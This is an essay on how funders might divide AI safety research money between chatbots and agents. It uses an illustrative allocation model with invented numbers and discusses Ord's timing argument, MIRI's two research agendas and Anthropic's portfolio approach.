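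Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has raised a doubt that applies to both hopes. His slides, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, list questions from a December 2025 alignment workshop, including whether researchers go "back and forth between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's LLMs" too easily. A theorist may prove something about an ideal agent and apply it to a chatbot, or an experimenter may apply a finding about a chatbot to a superintelligence, without the separate argument that either step needs.

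Conitzer's slides contain two examples of the difficulty, though they don't present them that way. In one, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model took turns writing a logic proof a few words at a time, and the proof was correct. It is hard to say which agent, if any, had the goal of finishing it, so a theory that begins with an agent and its utility function has no obvious way to describe what happened. In the other, Conitzer compares asking people for feedback on a superintelligence's decisions to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. People's ability to judge many of a chatbot's replies is weak evidence that they could judge decisions far beyond their understanding.

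### An illustrative model of the split

The numbers in this model are invented, and its purpose is only to show which facts matter. A funder divides a budget of 1 between two forms of AI. Form A will arrive with probability *p*, and otherwise form B will. The funder spends a share *x* on A and the rest on B, and a fraction *t* of the work for either form also counts for the other. The useful work is therefore

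- *a* = *x* + *t*(1 − *x*) if A arrives, and
- *b* = (1 − *x*) + *tx* if B arrives.

With logarithmic returns, the funder wants to make *p* log *a* + (1 − *p*) log *b* as large as possible. At the best split, moving a little money from one form to the other gains exactly as much as it loses, which happens when *p*/*a* = (1 − *p*)/*b*. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*) / (1 − *t*),

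up to a maximum of 1.

| Probability of A | Best share for A if *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.2 | *t* = 0.25 | *t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A funder who is 80% sure of A should put a fifth of the money into B if none of the work carries over. If a quarter carries over, all the money should go to A, because the work on A already provides as much protection against B as is worth buying. Just below that point, the decision hardly matters. When a fifth carries over (*t* = 0.2), putting everything into A instead of the ideal 95% loses the equivalent of about 0.4% of the budget. A funder who is only 60% sure of A should keep hedging until two-thirds of the work carries over.

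The logarithm assumes that every doubling of useful work brings the same benefit, whether a field grows from one researcher to two or from 1,000 to 2,000. It also treats having no useful work as infinitely bad, so with no transfer the best split always includes some funding for B. If benefits were proportional to the work, the funder should put everything into the more likely form, however small the difference. And if a form becomes safe only when researchers have fully solved some problem, splitting the budget might leave both forms unsafe.

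The model also leaves out the effect that research can have on *p*. Work on human feedback, for example, helped make chatbots a product. Safety work also probably transfers better from agents to chatbots than the reverse, because an agent can do most of the harm a chatbot can.

### What restores the case for hedging

In the model, B's best share is zero when *p* is 0.8 and *t* is 0.25. If failure with B would be twice as harmful as failure with A, B's outcome should count double, which raises its best share to 22%. A form that leaves people less time to intervene might well deserve this extra weight. So might a large population of agents that together can do what none can do alone, if researchers have mostly prepared for single systems.

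The model also leaves out timing. Suppose the funder spends half the money before anyone knows which form is coming and half afterwards. If researchers can work on B just as effectively once it appears, all the early money should go to A, even with no transfer, because the funder can still switch. But if B needs years of groundwork, and anything begun after it appears comes too late to help, about 27% of the early money should go to B.

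Less extreme delays can matter too, because skilled people leave. If B research would be only half as effective after its specialists dispersed, and keeping a small group together costs 2% of the budget, keeping the group is worth as much to the funder as increasing the budget by about 10%. A hospital can order more antibiotics within days, but it can't train a replacement for its only specialist pharmacist that quickly. MIRI's agent foundations team dispersed in 2024, while research on debate continued partly because Geoffrey Irving brought it with him when he changed employers.

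How a funder should split its money can also depend on what other funders do. In the example with *t* at 0.2, the field as a whole should spend 5% on B, so if everyone else pays only for A, a funder with a tenth of the field's money should give half of it to B. The lack of other funding is a reason to pay for B only if the field as a whole should spend something on B, which it shouldn't when *t* is 0.25 and the stakes are equal.

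The same model gives a rough test for whether to fund general research, meaning research intended to suit any form. Suppose there are *n* possible forms, specialised research on one doesn't help with the others, and a unit of general research is worth a fraction *g* of a unit of specialised research for each form. Once a funder has split specialised research in the best way, one more unit of it is worth the same whichever form it serves. A unit of general research provides *g* times that value for each of the *n* forms, so it is worth including in the portfolio if *g* is more than 1/*n*. General research therefore has to be more than half as useful as specialised research if there are two forms, but only more than a tenth as useful if there are ten.

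This strengthens the case for agent foundations if one expects many surprises. But nobody has measured *g*, and the theory has seldom produced a usable method, so it might fail even the easier test.

### Whether to do the work early

In July 2014, Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that people see distant dangers less clearly than near ones. A researcher who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that it was the wrong kind, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought such specific research might plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

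Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later, and a change of direction does more good the sooner it happens. Money, training and influence are also fairly safe investments, because people can apply them to whatever problem turns out to matter. Ord therefore suggested putting more of the next decade's effort into building up such resources and less into research on specific risks. At the time, the median expert in a survey expected a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

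Events since then support Ord only in part. Special oracle designs have found little use, as his argument would suggest. But the 2017 research by Christiano and colleagues was just as specific, and it would have been odd to delay it until chatbots existed, since it helped to create them. Ord did allow for early research that shows which risks are real or attracts more researchers, though not especially for early research that turns out to be directly useful.

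The essay also discusses work that has to happen in sequence, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. The need to work in sequence is the best reason to begin research on an unlikely form before anyone needs it, but it is also the consideration Ord was least sure about, because examples from business seemed to involve delays of a couple of years at most. If safety research is similar, a funder could usually wait until the research was needed and then switch to it.

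By 2026 Ord was more worried that the safety community was neglecting slow projects. Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Founding a research field or training students can also be very valuable after five years or more. If someone's best option would take five to ten years, Ord guessed that it would still be the best about half the time after accounting for the risk that it would come too late.

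The calculation is sound, but its result depends heavily on when transformative AI is expected. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of it within five years should expect the same book to keep only 30% of its value. Ord accepts that governments and universities should do more to prepare for early arrival. Ord's complaint is that AI safety specialists may have gone past hedging against early arrival and begun to bet on it, although he admits that it's hard to know everything they are working on.

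### MIRI's second agenda

MIRI made an unusually clear attempt to divide its research between different assumptions about future AI. In spring 2016, half of its research team (Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) took on the new machine-learning agenda while the others continued with agent foundations. According to slides for an August 2016 workshop, MIRI assumed that future AI might be much like the machine learning of the time and that AGI might arrive within 20 years. The new agenda also focused on AI that carries out limited tasks on instruction, so it was partly a bet on the form in which AI would be deployed.

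Its eight problems included ways to make such a system cautious. Suppose a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and considers cooking the cat. One line of research would help the robot recognise that its training hadn't settled whether cats are food, and ask someone. Another would have it assume that anything very unlike its earlier ingredients isn't food. A third, called mild optimisation, would have a system stop once it had done a job well enough, rather than use more resources to look for the best possible result.

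MIRI called this variety a hedge against the chance that some of the problems would prove unsolvable, but its insurance against a wrong view of future AI came from running the two agendas side by side.

The new agenda soon stalled. MIRI scored its own progress from 1, for limited, to 5, for sizable, and counted most of the agenda's work under error tolerance and value specification:

| Research area | Predicted score for 2016 | Actual score for 2016 |
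|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and related work | 5 | 5 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 |
| Trust in a more intelligent successor | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 |

MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) explains that the organisation reduced its focus on the agenda because the problems had proved "less obviously tractable" than its others. Money was not the obstacle, since MIRI raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times as much as the year before. It spent less than planned, mainly because the researchers working on the agenda had moved on to other projects.

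Taylor, who led the agenda, explained in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* that the main reason was that the problems were very hard. Taylor had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, whereas the problems in agent foundations came from a strong sense that a solution ought to exist. Taylor also preferred pure theory, which was a poor fit for the AAMLS problems because it was often unclear what would count as a solution. In practice, Taylor mostly worked on other things, including MIRI's mathematics of logical uncertainty.

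The half of MIRI's portfolio that ended first was based on the better forecast. It assumed that advanced AI would come from the machine learning of the 2010s, which proved correct. MIRI had come to think this more likely by 2017, as the agenda was fading, but it turned to other new research directions. These involved more programming and less publication, and they included the project that MIRI later said had largely failed.

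A funder can split a budget equally between the two forms and still get a very unequal division of work. My simple model does not capture this because it assumes that a unit of money buys a unit of useful research wherever the funder spends it. A hedge also needs people who want to work on the problem and have some idea how to start.

### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recommends a "portfolio approach" that spreads its bets across scenarios for how hard it will be to make AI safe, rather than across forms of deployment. If safety is easy, methods such as learning from human feedback are already largely sufficient, and the main concerns become misuse and disruption to society. In the intermediate scenario, disaster is possible but a substantial research effort can prevent it. If safety is practically impossible, Anthropic's job is to gather evidence of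 that and persuade the world to stop.

Anthropic's March 2023 document says little about deployment form and leaves open whether future AI systems will act independently or "merely generate information for humans". This was a fair description of what anyone knew at the time. The research programme includes interpretability, better human supervision, and training that rewards a sound process rather than a good result, with no separate part for each possibility. Most of this work could be useful for both chatbots and agents, so Anthropic was relying on its research to transfer between them, whether or not it thought of it that way.

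Anthropic was also betting on large models. It argued that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that methods such as debate work only on large models. It acknowledged that safety research at the frontier might speed up the release of dangerous technology. That risk is tolerable if safety is easy but very serious if it is impossible. Spreading money across the company's scenarios can't remove this conflict, because the same project can look wise in one scenario and reckless in another.

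Funders nevertheless have a good reason to hedge against misjudging the difficulty of safety before they hedge against misjudging the form AI will take. Anyone can see that companies have started to sell agents, and researchers can then change direction. Anthropic warned that a world in which safety is impossible might look like one in which it is easy until AI became very powerful, so a funder who waits for clear evidence of difficulty may get it too late.

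### What funders and governments have paid for

The large programmes of 2025 and 2026 vary more in their methods than in the systems they are meant for. Companies pay for most of the work on training models with feedback, though *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* found that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of the five big developers it compared. Outside funders support different methods. For example, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation, and the British and Canadian AI institutes all fund work on removing dangerous knowledge from models, which the review estimates occupies 10 to 50 people. This work is a useful alternative to teaching a model to refuse, but most of it is still research on language models.

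Governments have mostly adapted to new forms of AI as they appeared. The Singapore report on agents, for example, came only after the incidents of 2025. In the model, this is a decision to wait and switch, which works if researchers can do the necessary work quickly. The report's principles that could draw on computer security are encouraging on that point, but work on groups of agents had no similar field to draw on.

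The largest public investment in a different form of AI is the Canadian and German funding for LawZero's Scientist AI. It insures against agents proving too dangerous to rely on, even if everyone keeps building them. It offers less protection against a change in the underlying technology, because Scientist AI would also be a neural network that learns largely from text.

Safety research on systems other than language models is much rarer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) classified only two company papers as work on alternatives to deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies all current language models. One such alternative is "guaranteed safe AI". Its designers would define precisely what counts as safe, then look for a mathematical proof that a system stays below an agreed level of risk. This is hard with deep learning because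 nobody understands well enough how the networks reason. A proof would also be only as good as the definition of safety, so the old problem of leaving something out would remain.

Another alternative is whole brain emulation, which means copying how a brain works in a computer. The argument for it is that an emulation would think more like a person than current AI does. That might make it easier to understand, but it wouldn't guarantee safety, since people with a lot of power are not reliably safe.

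Two papers is very few, but the count covers companies that make their money from deep learning, which have the least reason to look for a replacement. A university or a government has more freedom to look. Either would still need researchers with a plausible first step, which MIRI's second agenda lacked.
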